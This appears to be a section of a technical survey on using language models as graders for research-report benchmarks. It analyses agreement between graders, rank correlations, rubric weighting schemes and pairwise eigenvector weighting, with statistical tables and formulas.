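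*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared graders on an unweighted checklist. Its tasks come from researchers' real projects, and an agent has to continue unfinished work. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash agreed on 92.76% of 9,874 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.717. Kappa was almost the same as in *RubricAtlas*, although raw agreement was seven points higher, because chance agreement was also higher. The graders passed 82% and 88% of the criteria, so they would have agreed on 74% of verdicts by chance, compared with 50% for the financial reports.

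Of the 715 disagreements, 648 were criteria that Qwen passed and DeepSeek failed. As with the financial reports, one grader was mostly just stricter.

Lin and colleagues compared how the DeepSeek and Qwen graders ranked seven systems on 20 tasks. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.964, which means that one pair of neighbouring systems changed places. Earlier scores from a third grader, GLM-5.3, gave a ranking that differed from DeepSeek's by two such swaps. These rankings use the average share of criteria passed. When a task counted only if every criterion passed, the mean correlation between graders fell from 0.952 to 0.903. Under that rule, a single changed verdict can decide a whole task, and DeepSeek and Qwen averaged more than one disagreement per answer.

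*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable result. It combines marks for single reports with direct comparisons between reports, and fixes the dimension weights at 30% each for responsiveness and evidence and 20% each for insight and readability. On 20 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reproduced GPT-5.5's ranking exactly, but the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking and GPT-5.5's was only 0.400.

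Gemini was also the least consistent of the three. When the researchers swapped the order of the two reports, Gemini changed its preference in 15.3% of comparisons, DeepSeek in 13.0%, and GPT-5.5 in 6.3%. This can't fully explain why Gemini's ranking differed, since DeepSeek changed its preference nearly as often and still matched the ranking.

A correlation of 0.400 can mean a small or a large disagreement, depending on the number of systems ranked. Without ties, Spearman's coefficient can equal exactly 0.400 for four, five or nine systems, but not for the seven used in most of the experiments in *CompareDR*. Moving one system two places is enough to produce it with four systems, while nine would require a much larger change in the ranking.

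### Why a high rank correlation can mislead

Graders are more likely to agree by luck when they rank only a few systems. Two graders whose rankings were unrelated would put three systems in the same order one time in six, and four systems one time in 24. For six systems, the chance is one in 720, so the match in *MiroEval* is unlikely to be luck.

Spacing between the systems matters more. Suppose changing the grader alters the gap between two systems by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. Systems five points apart would almost never change places, but systems 0.3 points apart, like the top two in the LongCat team's comparison, would do so 38% of the time. The same difference between graders would therefore produce a tau near 1 on a benchmark with widely spaced systems and a lower tau on one with closely spaced systems.

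Under the DeepSeek grader in *RubricAtlas*, a five-point gap separates the top seven of the ten systems from the bottom three, and 21 of the 45 pairs have one system from each group. If two graders agreed only on which systems belong in the bottom three, Kendall's tau would still average 0.47. The systems that DeepSeek ranked third to seventh are within 1.5 points of each other. Three of the ten pairs among them reversed order between graders, which gives a tau of 0.40 for those five systems.

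When the systems being graded differ widely in quality, a high correlation between two graders is good evidence that strong systems will stay ahead of weak ones if the grader changes. But a developer whose new version leads the old one by half a point learns little from that correlation about whether the lead would hold. The developer can learn more from how often pairs of systems with a similar gap switched order when the grader changed.

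### RACE's four graders

Du and colleagues compared four graders before choosing one for DeepResearch Bench. They checked each grader against the experts' ratings of four systems' reports on 50 Chinese tasks. The overall figure in the table is the average of the share in the second column and three correlations with those ratings.

| Grader | Pairs matching the experts | Overall agreement | Average cost per task |
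|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 71.33% | 72.56 | $0.13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.78% | 72.28 | $0.47 |
| o4-mini | 70.89% | 71.63 | $0.04 |
| o3 | 68.11% | 68.58 | $0.37 |

The four graders matched the experts about equally well. Fifty tasks with four reports each give 300 pairs, so each percentage in the second column has a standard error of about 2.6 points if the pairs are independent. The largest difference, between Gemini and o3, is 3.2 points.

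The table does not show how often the graders agreed with one another. Gemini and Claude each missed the experts' choice on about 29% of pairs. They would agree with each other about 99% of the time if they missed the same pairs, 59% if their misses were independent, and only 42% if they never missed the same pair. Measuring their agreement requires comparing the graders directly, and the reports and verdicts from this experiment would be enough to do that.

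It is also unclear whether each grader chose its own weights. In RACE, the same "Judge LLM" produces the criteria, weights and verdicts, and Du and colleagues ran the full method with each of the four models. Read literally, this means o3 graded with criteria and weights it wrote itself. But Du and colleagues do not say so explicitly when they describe the comparison, and they could have kept Gemini's rubrics and changed only the model that gave the verdicts. The benchmark's code now supplies stored criteria, which makes it easy to keep the rubrics fixed in this way.

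If all the models used the same rubrics, o3's lower score reflects its verdicts, but if each model wrote its own, o3 might have given sound verdicts on poorly chosen criteria. The weights alone are a less likely cause, since removing all of them from Gemini's rubrics changed Gemini's agreement with the experts by only 0.2 points. However, o3's own weights could have done more harm.

### Separating the weights from the verdicts

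Most of these tests cannot show how much disagreement comes from the weights, because the grader did not choose any. Researchers fixed the weights in *RubricAtlas* and *CompareDR*, experts chose them for the ResearcherBench test in *Autorubric*, and the checklist in *ARE-bench* has none, so these results describe only verdicts. The grader normally sets the weights in *MiroEval*, but the paper does not report whether the Gemini models wrote new ones after the swap. If they did, the weights, some of the dimensions and the verdicts all changed together.

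One comparison suggests that weights could matter as much as the choice of grader. Wang and colleagues kept DeepSeek's verdicts but reversed the ratio of their two weights, so that common questions counted twice as much as less common ones. This reversed six pairs in the original ranking (tau = 0.73), whereas changing the grader reversed three. The reweighting was large, moving roughly a third of the total weight. Equal weights, a smaller change, gave a tau of 0.96. The effect of letting graders choose their own weights would depend on how much those weights differ between graders.

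A crossed design can separate disagreement caused by the graders' weights from disagreement caused by their verdicts. Graders A and B each set weights for the same criteria and give verdicts on the same reports. The researcher then calculates the total score for every combination of weights and verdicts.

In the earlier example, grader A gives the report 7.2 for depth and 4.5 for readability, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Grader B might give the same report 6.0 and 6.5, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

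| | A's verdicts | B's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| A's weights | 6.39 | 6.15 |
| B's weights | 5.58 | 6.30 |

Graders A and B disagree on both weights and verdicts, but an ordinary swap obscures this because it compares only their totals, 6.39 and 6.30. Changing A's weights to B's while keeping A's verdicts lowers the score by 0.81, and changing A's verdicts to B's while keeping A's weights lowers it by 0.24.

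Write $S_{XY}$ for the total with weights from $X$ and verdicts from $Y$. Averaging over both sets of verdicts gives the effect of the weights:

$$E_{\text{weights}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{BA} - S_{AA}) + (S_{BB} - S_{AB})\big]$$

Here it is −0.33. The matching formula for the verdicts gives +0.24, and the two add up to the observed change of −0.09. The earlier split depended on order, and the averaging removes that dependence.

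The table also contains an interaction, which is how much the effect of the weights depends on whose verdicts they multiply:

$$S_{BB} - S_{BA} - S_{AB} + S_{AA} = \sum_i (w^B_i - w^A_i)(s^B_i - s^A_i)$$

In the example it is 0.96, because B gives more weight to readability and also marks it more generously. If a grader regularly did this, its scores would favour readable reports through both the weights and the verdicts. A test that changes only one of the two would miss that pattern.

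To compare rankings, the researcher would score every system in each cell and calculate tau between the resulting orders. Tau within a column measures the effect of changing the weights, and tau within a row measures the effect of changing the grader's verdicts. Yang and colleagues changed the weighting model and kept the verdicts fixed, which fills one column of such a grid, but they measured accuracy rather than agreement between rankings.

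Extending the grid to four graders takes only four rounds of marking the reports to fill all 16 cells, because setting the weights takes a few short requests per task and the rest is arithmetic. Each grader should set its weights and mark the reports more than once, so that the researcher can tell real differences between models from ordinary variation between runs.

All graders must use the same criteria so that their weights apply to the same items. If one of the graders wrote those criteria, the researcher should repeat the test with criteria from another model, because graders may apply their own wording more consistently. The graders must also give their verdicts without seeing the weights. If they do see them, the weights may influence the verdicts, and every cell needs its own round of grading.

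## Do graders score by the weights they state?

Swapping one grader's weights for another's makes sense only if the weights determine the score. Whether they do depends on who does the arithmetic.

### Totals from code and totals from the grader

In RACE, the grader gives a mark on each criterion, and a program multiplies each mark by its weight and adds up the results. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this explicit aggregation in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They also describe implicit aggregation, in which the grader reads the criteria and their weights and returns one overall score, so it could ignore the weights.

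*Taming Variability* (2025) grades short answers in this second way. Its rubric gives correctness a weight of 0.60, faithfulness 0.20, completeness 0.15 and clarity 0.05, and a small Llama model returns a single number from 0 to 100. An answer that deserves 90, 80, 50 and 70 on these criteria, in that order, should get 81. If the grader returns 70, nobody can tell from that number whether it gave completeness too much weight, scored correctness harshly or picked a round number.

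Implicit aggregation can still be useful. Gunjal and colleagues used both implicit and explicit aggregation to reward a model during training, and the implicit version gave the best results overall. For the explicit version, they set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls. They warn that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle", but they tried only one set of weights. A good training signal also doesn't show that the grader applied the weights it read.

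Code applies the weights exactly, but a criterion's actual influence also depends on how much its scores vary. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) makes the same point.

### Schematic adherence

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how closely a grader's overall verdict follows from its own scores on individual dimensions. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. The grader compares each answer with a baseline model's answer on five dimensions: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The prompt then tells the grader to consider how much each dimension should matter for that task, without asking for numerical weights, and to choose one of five overall verdicts, from much better to much worse.

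For comparison $i$, let $o_i$ be the overall verdict and $f_{ij}$ the score on dimension $j$. The researchers fitted

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

The coefficients $\beta_j$ are the weights that best reproduce the grader's verdicts, $\hat{o}_i$ is the verdict those weights predict, and $\bar{o}$ is the average verdict. A grader that always applied the same weights would have an $R^2$ of 1, apart from rounding. A second fit adds squares and products of the scores, to allow for curved relations and for cases where the effect of one dimension depends on the score on another. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two $R^2$ values, and the remaining variation in the verdicts is unexplained.

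| Grader | Unexplained | Linear $R^2$ | $R^2$ with squares and products |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | 0.703 | 0.738 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% | 0.518 | 0.554 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 51.9% | 0.459 | 0.481 |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 60.0–60.6% | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning | 70.8% | 0.260 | 0.292 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 87.4–90.5% | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 |

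The dimensions were also hard to tell apart. The rank correlation, averaged over the four graders, was above 0.93 for most pairs of dimensions.

### What a low fit shows

Feuer and colleagues found that no single formula of the kind they fitted reproduces the verdicts. They conclude that many graders fail to follow their own rubrics, but such a formula could fit a grader's verdicts badly even if the grader followed its weights perfectly.

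One reason is that the prompt asks for different weights on each task, while the regression uses one set for all 500 questions. Suppose a grader scores two uncorrelated dimensions with equal spread, weighting them 0.8 and 0.2 on half the tasks and 0.2 and 0.8 on the other half. The best single set of weights is 0.5 and 0.5, which leaves 26% of the variation unexplained, the same share that the regression leaves unexplained for GPT-4o-mini.

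But the high correlations make this explanation less likely. If the two dimensions have a correlation of 0.93, the total barely depends on the weights, so the same changes in weights leave only 1.3% unexplained. Changing weights therefore cannot account for much of the misfit if the dimensions are that closely correlated within individual comparisons.

A grader might also follow a sensible rule that isn't a weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that in a weighted sum, an answer that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost points by meeting easier ones. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, prevents this with rules in its scoring code. Failing a must-pass criterion caps the score, for example at 0.60, and violating a precondition, such as the requirement to leave the project's own tests untouched, reduces it to zero. A grader that applied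 such rules internally would be consistent, but a weighted sum would fit its scores poorly.

The second fit, which adds squares and products, should catch many rules of this kind. If a grader took the lower of two uncorrelated, normally distributed scores, the linear fit would leave 27% of the variance unexplained and the second fit would leave 3%. In the actual results, the extra terms explained only another two to four percentage points. A smooth non-linear rule is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though both fits could miss a cap that applies only occasionally.

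Some of the misfit comes from the software, which recorded a tie whenever it couldn't find a verdict in the grader's output. This happened for less than 0.1% of GPT-4o-mini's scores, but for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's in the first two test settings. If every failure had changed an overall verdict to a tie and left the dimension scores unchanged, a 17% failure rate would leave roughly 17% unexplained. Most of DeepSeek's misfit must have other causes, such as chance or the influence of qualities outside the rubric.

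A more direct test would have the grader write down its weights for each task, then compare its overall score with the weighted sum. It would also need newer graders, since these four are well behind those that benchmarks use in 2026.

A linear fit explains the final rankings far better than the individual verdicts, with an $R^2$ of 0.998. Feuer and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's Elo-style method, which converts wins and losses into ratings and, they argue, hides the underlying uncertainty. But averaging over hundreds of questions and having few systems would also improve the fit. If the fit used one point per system, it had at most twelve points, and the version with squared and product terms has 21 coefficients, enough to fit any twelve points perfectly.

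### JudgeProfile

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) inferred graders' weights from the choices the graders made. They had 21 models choose the better answer in 50,013 pairs. In separate requests, the models judged which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, empathy and factual accuracy. The models made each of these comparisons twice, once with the answers in each order.

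Let $d_k$ be 1 if the grader finds more of attribute $k$ in answer A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if it gives no consistent answer. The researchers then used logistic regression to find the weights $w_k$ that best predict the grader's choices:

$$\Pr(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_k w_k d_k)}}$$

The constant $b$ allows for a general preference for A or B. Suppose $b$ is zero, correctness has a weight of 1.2 and conciseness has a weight of 0.5. If A is more correct and B is more concise, the sum is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, and the predicted chance that the grader chooses A is 67%.

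Across the 19 graders, the fitted weights predicted 82% of choices on average. Each grader's weights were stable, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99 between two halves of the data, but the weights of different graders correlated at only 0.61 on average. For example, Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness, while the newer Gemma-4-31B weighted instruction adherence above correctness.

These differences don't show that weights cause most disagreements. Graders who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, which seems to implicate the weights, but that figure counts only comparisons on which each grader gave the same answer in both orders. With a single order, graders agreed on attributes no more often than on winners (76.5% against 76.7% across all pairs). When they chose different winners, they also agreed less on some of the most important attributes,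 such as factual accuracy (64.2%).

Cao and colleagues also swapped in another grader's weights and attribute judgments separately. Swapping the weights lowered prediction accuracy from 82.2% to 79.9%, and swapping the judgments lowered it to 73.9%. They caution that the swaps aren't matched in size, so the drops don't measure each part's causal effect.

The next experiment tested whether a prompt can change a grader's priorities. For each grader and dataset, the researchers found the six attributes that best predicted the reference labels, which came from people, other models or benchmark answers. They then tried two methods. The first put these six attributes in the prompt as criteria. The second kept the grader's existing attribute judgments and fitted six new weights to the labels. The table shows how often each method picked the labelled winner in 11,765 new pairs.

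| Grader | No rubric | Six criteria in the prompt | Six fitted weights | Difference between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79% | 66.83% | 68.58% | +1.75 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74% | 68.14% | 70.94% | +2.80 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91% | 68.07% | 70.69% | +2.62 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79% | 73.33% | 73.26% | −0.07 |

The fitted method probably did better on three models because the prompt named the criteria but left the grader to decide how much each one mattered. The regression learned this from thousands of labelled examples, separately for each dataset. This helps a lot when priorities differ as much as they did here, where the more verbose answer was the labelled winner 79% of the time in one dataset and 27% in another. The fitted method also used attribute judgments from separate requests in both orders, which may have made those judgments more reliable.

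The experiment shows that naming a criterion in the prompt is an unreliable way to set its importance. When the prompt listed the six criteria, Qwen3.5-4B chose the labelled winner more often, but its inferred weights moved further from those that best fit the labels. The other three graders' inferred weights moved closer. The prompt stated no weights, so the experiment doesn't test whether graders follow stated weights.

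### When dimensions rise and fall together

When scores on different dimensions correlate as strongly as they do in Arena-Hard Auto, a ranking can look more dependable than it is. Suppose two graders score the same three reports. The first judges depth and readability separately, while the second grader's assessment of a report's depth influences its readability score.

| Report | First grader: depth, readability | Total at 0.8/0.2 | Total at 0.2/0.8 | Second grader: depth, readability | Total at 0.8/0.2 | Total at 0.2/0.8 |
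|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 5 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 9, 8.5 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| B | 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| C | 5, 8 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 5, 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.4 |

Swapping the weights reverses the first grader's ranking but leaves the second grader's unchanged. The second ranking is stable only because that grader's readability scores repeat its depth scores, so they don't show that C is the easiest report to read.

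For two dimensions with equal spread and a correlation of $\rho$, the totals under weights of 0.8/0.2 and 0.2/0.8 have a correlation of

$$r = \frac{0.32 + 0.68\rho}{0.68 + 0.32\rho}$$

The correlation $r$ between scores before and after the swap is 0.47 when the dimensions are unrelated and 0.97 when $\rho$ is 0.93. If the scores are normally distributed, the swap reverses the order of a random pair of systems with probability $\arccos(r)/\pi$, which is 34% in the first case and 7% in the second.

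A high correlation across all systems can also hide differences between close rivals. In the earlier table of scores from Du and colleagues, insight and readability have a correlation of 0.85 across the six systems, largely because the top two lead on both. Among the other four, the correlation is −0.75, so the choice between insight and readability matters most where the totals are closest. Four systems are too few for a precise estimate, but the reversal shows why a benchmark should check correlations among close systems separately.

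High correlations between scores can arise because a capable system writes reports that are both deeper and clearer, or because the grader lets a general impression affect every score, an error called the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, separates the two causes by removing the part of each score that a statistical model attributes to the essay's real quality. For the language-model graders, the correlations between qualities were 0.48 to 0.79 before this step and averaged 0.26 after it, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across graders. The results depend on the method's assumptions. For the same human raters, the remaining correlations were 0.00 to 0.26 with one calibration and 0.36 to 0.59 with another.

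Scoring each dimension in a separate request may reduce the halo effect. When Feuer and colleagues tried this, the scores changed dramatically but the ranking of systems stayed largely the same, so joint scoring wasn't the main reason for the ranking.

### Should the grader see the weights?

A grader needs to see the weights if it returns an overall score, but not if a formula combines its verdicts. In their study of code patches, Gerek and colleagues withheld the weights so that they couldn't bias the verdicts. No published experiment seems to have compared a grader's verdicts with and without the weights, so the size of this bias is unknown.

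A grader may be stricter on criteria with high weights. Suppose a report deserves 6 on each of two criteria, so its total should be 6 under any weights. If the grader sees weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and takes a point off the more important criterion, the total falls to 5.3. With equal weights, neither criterion stands out and the total stays at 6. The weights have then changed the score on a criterion, which they shouldn't affect, and recalculating totals from stored verdicts would miss this.

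Scores can also influence the weights. In the Arena-Hard Auto prompt, the grader scores the dimensions before it considers their weights. This keeps the weights from influencing the scores, but it lets the grader choose weights that favour the answer it already prefers. To prevent both problems, the grader can set the weights in one conversation, before it sees any answer, and give its verdicts in another.

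The main argument for showing the weights is that the grader can use them to judge how seriously to take a criterion. A grader might accept a passing mention of side effects if the criterion is optional but expect a full discussion if it is essential. A negative weight also shows that a criterion describes a fault. The criterion's wording can convey this instead by stating how full the discussion must be. Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that meeting the criterion always raises the score.

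Hiding the weights may not hide a criterion's importance, because words such as "must" also reveal it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies the related question of whether a rubric's text contains clues to the verdict even without the answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) grades one criterion per request in its main runs to avoid halo effects. This at least keeps the grader from comparing a criterion with the rest of the rubric, but a rubric with 25 criteria then takes 25 requests per report instead of one.

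A benchmark could measure how seeing the weights affects a grader's verdicts by having it grade the same reports with the weights hidden, with the real weights shown, and with the weights shuffled among the criteria. If the verdicts were stricter on criteria that received high weights in the shuffle, by more than they vary between repeat runs, the displayed weights would be the cause.

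## Are grader-chosen weights better than equal weights?

Equal weights never change between runs and take no work to produce. Letting a model choose the weights sacrifices that stability, which is worth doing only if the chosen weights make the benchmark's scores more accurate. The usual test is to count how often the answer that scores higher under each set of weights is also the one human judges prefer.

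### RACE with and without its weights

Du and colleagues tested RACE by removing one part at a time and comparing the results with expert ratings of four agents' reports on 50 Chinese tasks. They used the same ratings to compare graders. The overall figure is again the average of pairwise agreement and three correlations.

| Version of RACE | Overall | Pairs matching the experts | Spearman correlation within tasks |
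|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.56 | 71.33% | 59.12 |
| No weights at all | 72.11 | 71.11% | 58.17 |
| No dimension weights | 71.94 | 70.89% | 57.22 |
| No criterion weights | 71.60 | 70.67% | 56.27 |
| Same criteria for every task | 70.65 | 68.33% | 57.70 |
| Target and reference in reverse order | 69.75 | 69.56% | 55.49 |
| No reference report | 68.19 | 66.56% | 51.23 |

Removing all the weights lowered pairwise agreement by 0.22 percentage points. With 300 pairs, that is two-thirds of a pair, far too small a difference to distinguish from noise. If the weights changed RACE's preference on only 10 pairs, chance alone would typically produce a net gain or loss of about three pairs ($\sqrt{10}$), or one percentage point. If they changed 3% of preferences, a study would need about 25,000 pairs for a gap of 0.22 points to reach two standard errors.

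The correlations are no more decisive. The within-task Spearman figure comes from 37 tasks with four reports each, and swapping two reports that are next to each other in a task's ranking changes that task's coefficient by at least 0.2. One or two swaps across all tasks could therefore explain the drop from 59.12 to 58.17. The correlation between the four agents' average scores was slightly higher without weights (99.69) than with them (99.54).

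Removing either set of weights alone also did more harm than removing both. If each set made RACE more accurate, removing both should normally have done the most harm, so differences of less than a point in this table are probably random. Reversing the order of the two reports should make no difference, but it lowered the overall figure six times as much as removing the weights did.

The experiment doesn't show that weights are useless, because most pairs of reports rank in the same order with the grader's weights as with equal weights. RACE's sample weights for the question about charging stations differ from equal weights by 0.15 of the total. By the earlier bound, if one report's advantage over another varies by two points across the dimensions, a difference that size can reverse their order only when their totals are within 0.3 points.

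### Why some criteria should count for more

Yang and colleagues illustrate the case for unequal weights with a question about the capital of France. One answer correctly gives Paris. Another gives the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing. If the rubric has one criterion each for the correct city, a heading and a friendly closing, equal weights give the wrong answer two-thirds of the points and the right answer one-third.

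In their second example, three criteria are nearly identical. One answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours, while a less informative one makes a recommendation that satisfies all three. With equal weights, that recommendation counts three times, so the less informative answer scores higher.

A model that writes a long rubric can easily produce both of these weaknesses. Weights can still help if they are coarse. Gunjal and colleagues have a model sort criteria into levels. Omitting an essential criterion "invalidates the response", an important one strongly affects quality, and an optional one covers style or extra depth. Coarse levels should also reduce random variation, since a model that gives a criterion a weight of 0.20 on one run and 0.25 on another may label it important both times. A criterion on the border between two levels can still change level between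 runs.

But even when the model gives an essential criterion the largest weight, a weighted sum may still favor an answer that fails it. In the Paris example, correctness needs more than half the total weight for the right answer to win. If it gets 0.49 and the other two criteria share 0.51, the wrong answer still scores higher. Capping the score of any incorrect answer would be safer.

### The same verdicts under different weights

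Yang and colleagues compared weighting methods, including equal weights, using the same criteria and verdicts for each. They first removed any weights that came with the rubrics, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave yes-or-no verdicts. The table shows the share of pairs in which the labelled answer scored higher, with ties counted as half.

| Weights | RubricBench | ResearchQA | JudgeBench | RM-Chat | Chat-Hard | Precise-IF | Mean |
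|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.771 | 0.583 | 0.762 | 0.740 | 0.805 | 0.720 | 0.730 |
| Direct, all in one request | 0.778 | 0.589 | 0.770 | 0.731 | 0.802 | 0.723 | 0.732 |
| Averaged over requests, as in RACE | 0.780 | 0.601 | 0.768 | 0.757 | 0.810 | 0.756 | 0.745 |
| Coarse importance levels | 0.782 | 0.604 | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.746 | 0.745 |
| Based on correlations | 0.780 | 0.610 | 0.772 | 0.760 | 0.815 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
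| Pairwise comparisons | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.783 | 0.769 | 0.818 | 0.762 | 0.757 |

Asking a model directly for all the weights barely helped. It raised accuracy by less than a point on four benchmarks and lowered it on RM-Chat and Chat-Hard. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives sizes for all of these benchmarks except JudgeBench, which total 2,639 pairs. If both teams used the same pairs, direct weights led to about six more correct judgments across these pairs, and three or four fewer on the 387 pairs in RM-Chat.

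Pairwise comparisons gained about 70 pairs on the same five benchmarks. Even if they changed the result on a quarter of all pairs, chance would typically produce a net difference of only about 26, so the gain is unlikely to be luck.

Part of the gain may come from breaking ties. With yes-or-no verdicts and equal weights, two answers tie whenever they meet the same number of criteria. If 20% of pairs tied and unequal weights picked the better answer in 60% of them, accuracy would rise by two points, which is most of the improvement seen here. RACE gives marks from 0 to 10, which should produce fewer ties, so better weights might help it less.

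In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that direct weights did better than equal weights with GPT-4o as grader. Accuracy rose from 70.0% to 72.4% on 350 JudgeBench pairs, and from 71.2% to 72.6% on about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers. The second gain is smaller but stronger evidence, because it amounts to roughly 140 pairs, compared with about 8 for the first.

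Direct weights may have helped more because the rubrics were longer. Shen and colleagues had a model repeatedly split broad criteria into narrower ones, which produced about 20 criteria per task on JudgeBench, and longer lists can include more minor items. Weights helped most when the rubric was poor. When the model wrote its criteria after seeing sample answers from a weaker mix of models, equal weights reached 54.3% on JudgeBench and direct weights reached 60.0%.

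### How pairwise comparisons become weights

The most accurate method in the table uses many simpler comparisons. For each one, the weighting model receives the user's prompt, the full rubric and two highlighted criteria, but no answers. It picks the criterion that should carry more weight, or neither. The program then repeats the comparison with the two criteria in the opposite order.

If the model picks criterion $i$ over criterion $j$ both times, the program writes a fixed ratio $\alpha$ in row $i$, column $j$ of a matrix, and $1/\alpha$ in row $j$, column $i$. If the model picks neither, or its choices conflict, the program writes 1 in both cells. An unstable preference therefore pulls the two weights towards equality instead of favouring one at random.

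With a ratio of 2 and a clear order of three criteria, the matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 2 \\ \tfrac12 & 1 & 2 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weights are the principal eigenvector of this matrix, the positive solution of

$$A w = \lambda_{\max} w, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Each product $a_{ij} w_j$ is an estimate of criterion $i$'s weight based on criterion $j$'s. The eigenvector is the set of weights for which the averages of these estimates are proportional to the weights themselves. Here the weights are about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20.

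These weights can't match every entry. If the first criterion is twice as important as the second, and the second twice as important as the third, the first should be four times as important as the third, but the matrix contains a 2. The consistency index measures this kind of mismatch among $K$ criteria:

$$\mathrm{CI} = \frac{\lambda_{\max} - K}{K - 1}$$

The index is zero when the weights reproduce every comparison exactly. For the clear order, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 3.054 and the index is 0.027. To compare rubrics of different lengths, the program divides the index by the average index for random matrices of the same size, which gives the consistency ratio. The standard average for three criteria is 0.58, so the ratio here is about 0.05.

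Now suppose the model prefers the first criterion to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No weights can satisfy all three choices. The eigenvector gives each criterion a weight of one-third, the consistency index rises to 0.25, and the consistency ratio rises to about 0.43.

If the consistency ratio exceeds a set threshold, the weighting model compares every pair again with its earlier choices and reasons in the prompt. The program keeps the new matrix only if its ratio is lower. Yang and colleagues allowed one revision. A low ratio doesn't show that the choices are right, because a model that never picks one criterion over another gets a perfect ratio of zero and produces equal weights.

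The fixed ratio also limits how unequal the weights can be. Each entry in one row is at most $\alpha^2$ times the matching entry in another, so at a ratio of 2 no criterion can get more than four times the weight of another. In the Paris example, if the model ranks correctness first, the heading second and the closing third, a ratio of 2 gives correctness a weight of only 0.49, and the wrong answer still scores higher. The ratio must exceed about 2.06 for the correct answer to score higher.

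Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, the source of the eigenvector method, uses a graded scale. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) lists some of its levels, such as 1 for equal importance, 3 for a slight preference and 5 for a clear one. Larger differences in importance can then produce larger differences in weight, but the model must judge the size of each difference. *AHP-Powered LLM Reasoning for Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Open-Ended Responses* uses only the order of the model's list. It gives every criterion a ratio of 3 over each later one, so any three criteria get weights of roughly 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14.

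### Where the gain comes from

Yang and colleagues also tested their method with parts changed or removed. When GPT-4.1 compared all the pairs in one request for each display order, mean accuracy across the six benchmarks fell from 75.7% to about 74%. On JudgeBench it fell to 75.8%, slightly below equal weights. Without the revision that corrects contradictions, mean accuracy fell only to 74.9%. Asking about one pair at a time therefore seems to matter more than the revision.

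Comparing criteria in pairs isn't always enough to produce this gain. MAPLE, an earlier method included in the experiment, also compares pairs, but it converts the choices into weights with a different statistical model and doesn't check whether the choices are consistent. It averaged 74.0%, less than RACE's simpler averaging did.

The team chose the ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark. If they chose them using the same pairs as the reported results, the method had an unfair advantage over equal weights, which have nothing to tune. But tuning the ratio probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because on four benchmarks, every ratio they tried from 2 upwards gave a higher average accuracy than the best competing method.

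The method also takes many requests, since $K$ criteria need $K(K-1)$ comparisons. RACE's four dimensions would need only 12, but a list of 25 criteria would need 600, and a revision would double that. GPT-4.1 read an average of 40,000 to 186,000 tokens per task, depending on the benchmark. A benchmark could compute the weights once and reuse them for every system, because the weights depend only on the task and the criteria.

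### Changing the weighting model or the grader

Yang and colleagues tried five weighting models on fixed verdicts, and also tried five graders with the weighting model fixed. The table gives the pairwise method's lowest and highest accuracy in each case.

| Benchmark | Five weighting models | Five graders | Graders without GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Chat | 0.756–0.769 | 0.673–0.769 | 0.715–0.769 |
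| Chat-Hard | 0.818–0.823 | 0.810–0.820 | 0.812–0.820 |
| Precise-IF | 0.750–0.770 | 0.655–0.769 | 0.748–0.769 |
| RubricBench | 0.789–0.797 | 0.773–0.804 | 0.792–0.804 |
| ResearchQA | 0.601–0.615 | 0.580–0.618 | 0.604–0.618 |
| JudgeBench | 0.777–0.783 | 0.607–0.830 | 0.715–0.830 |

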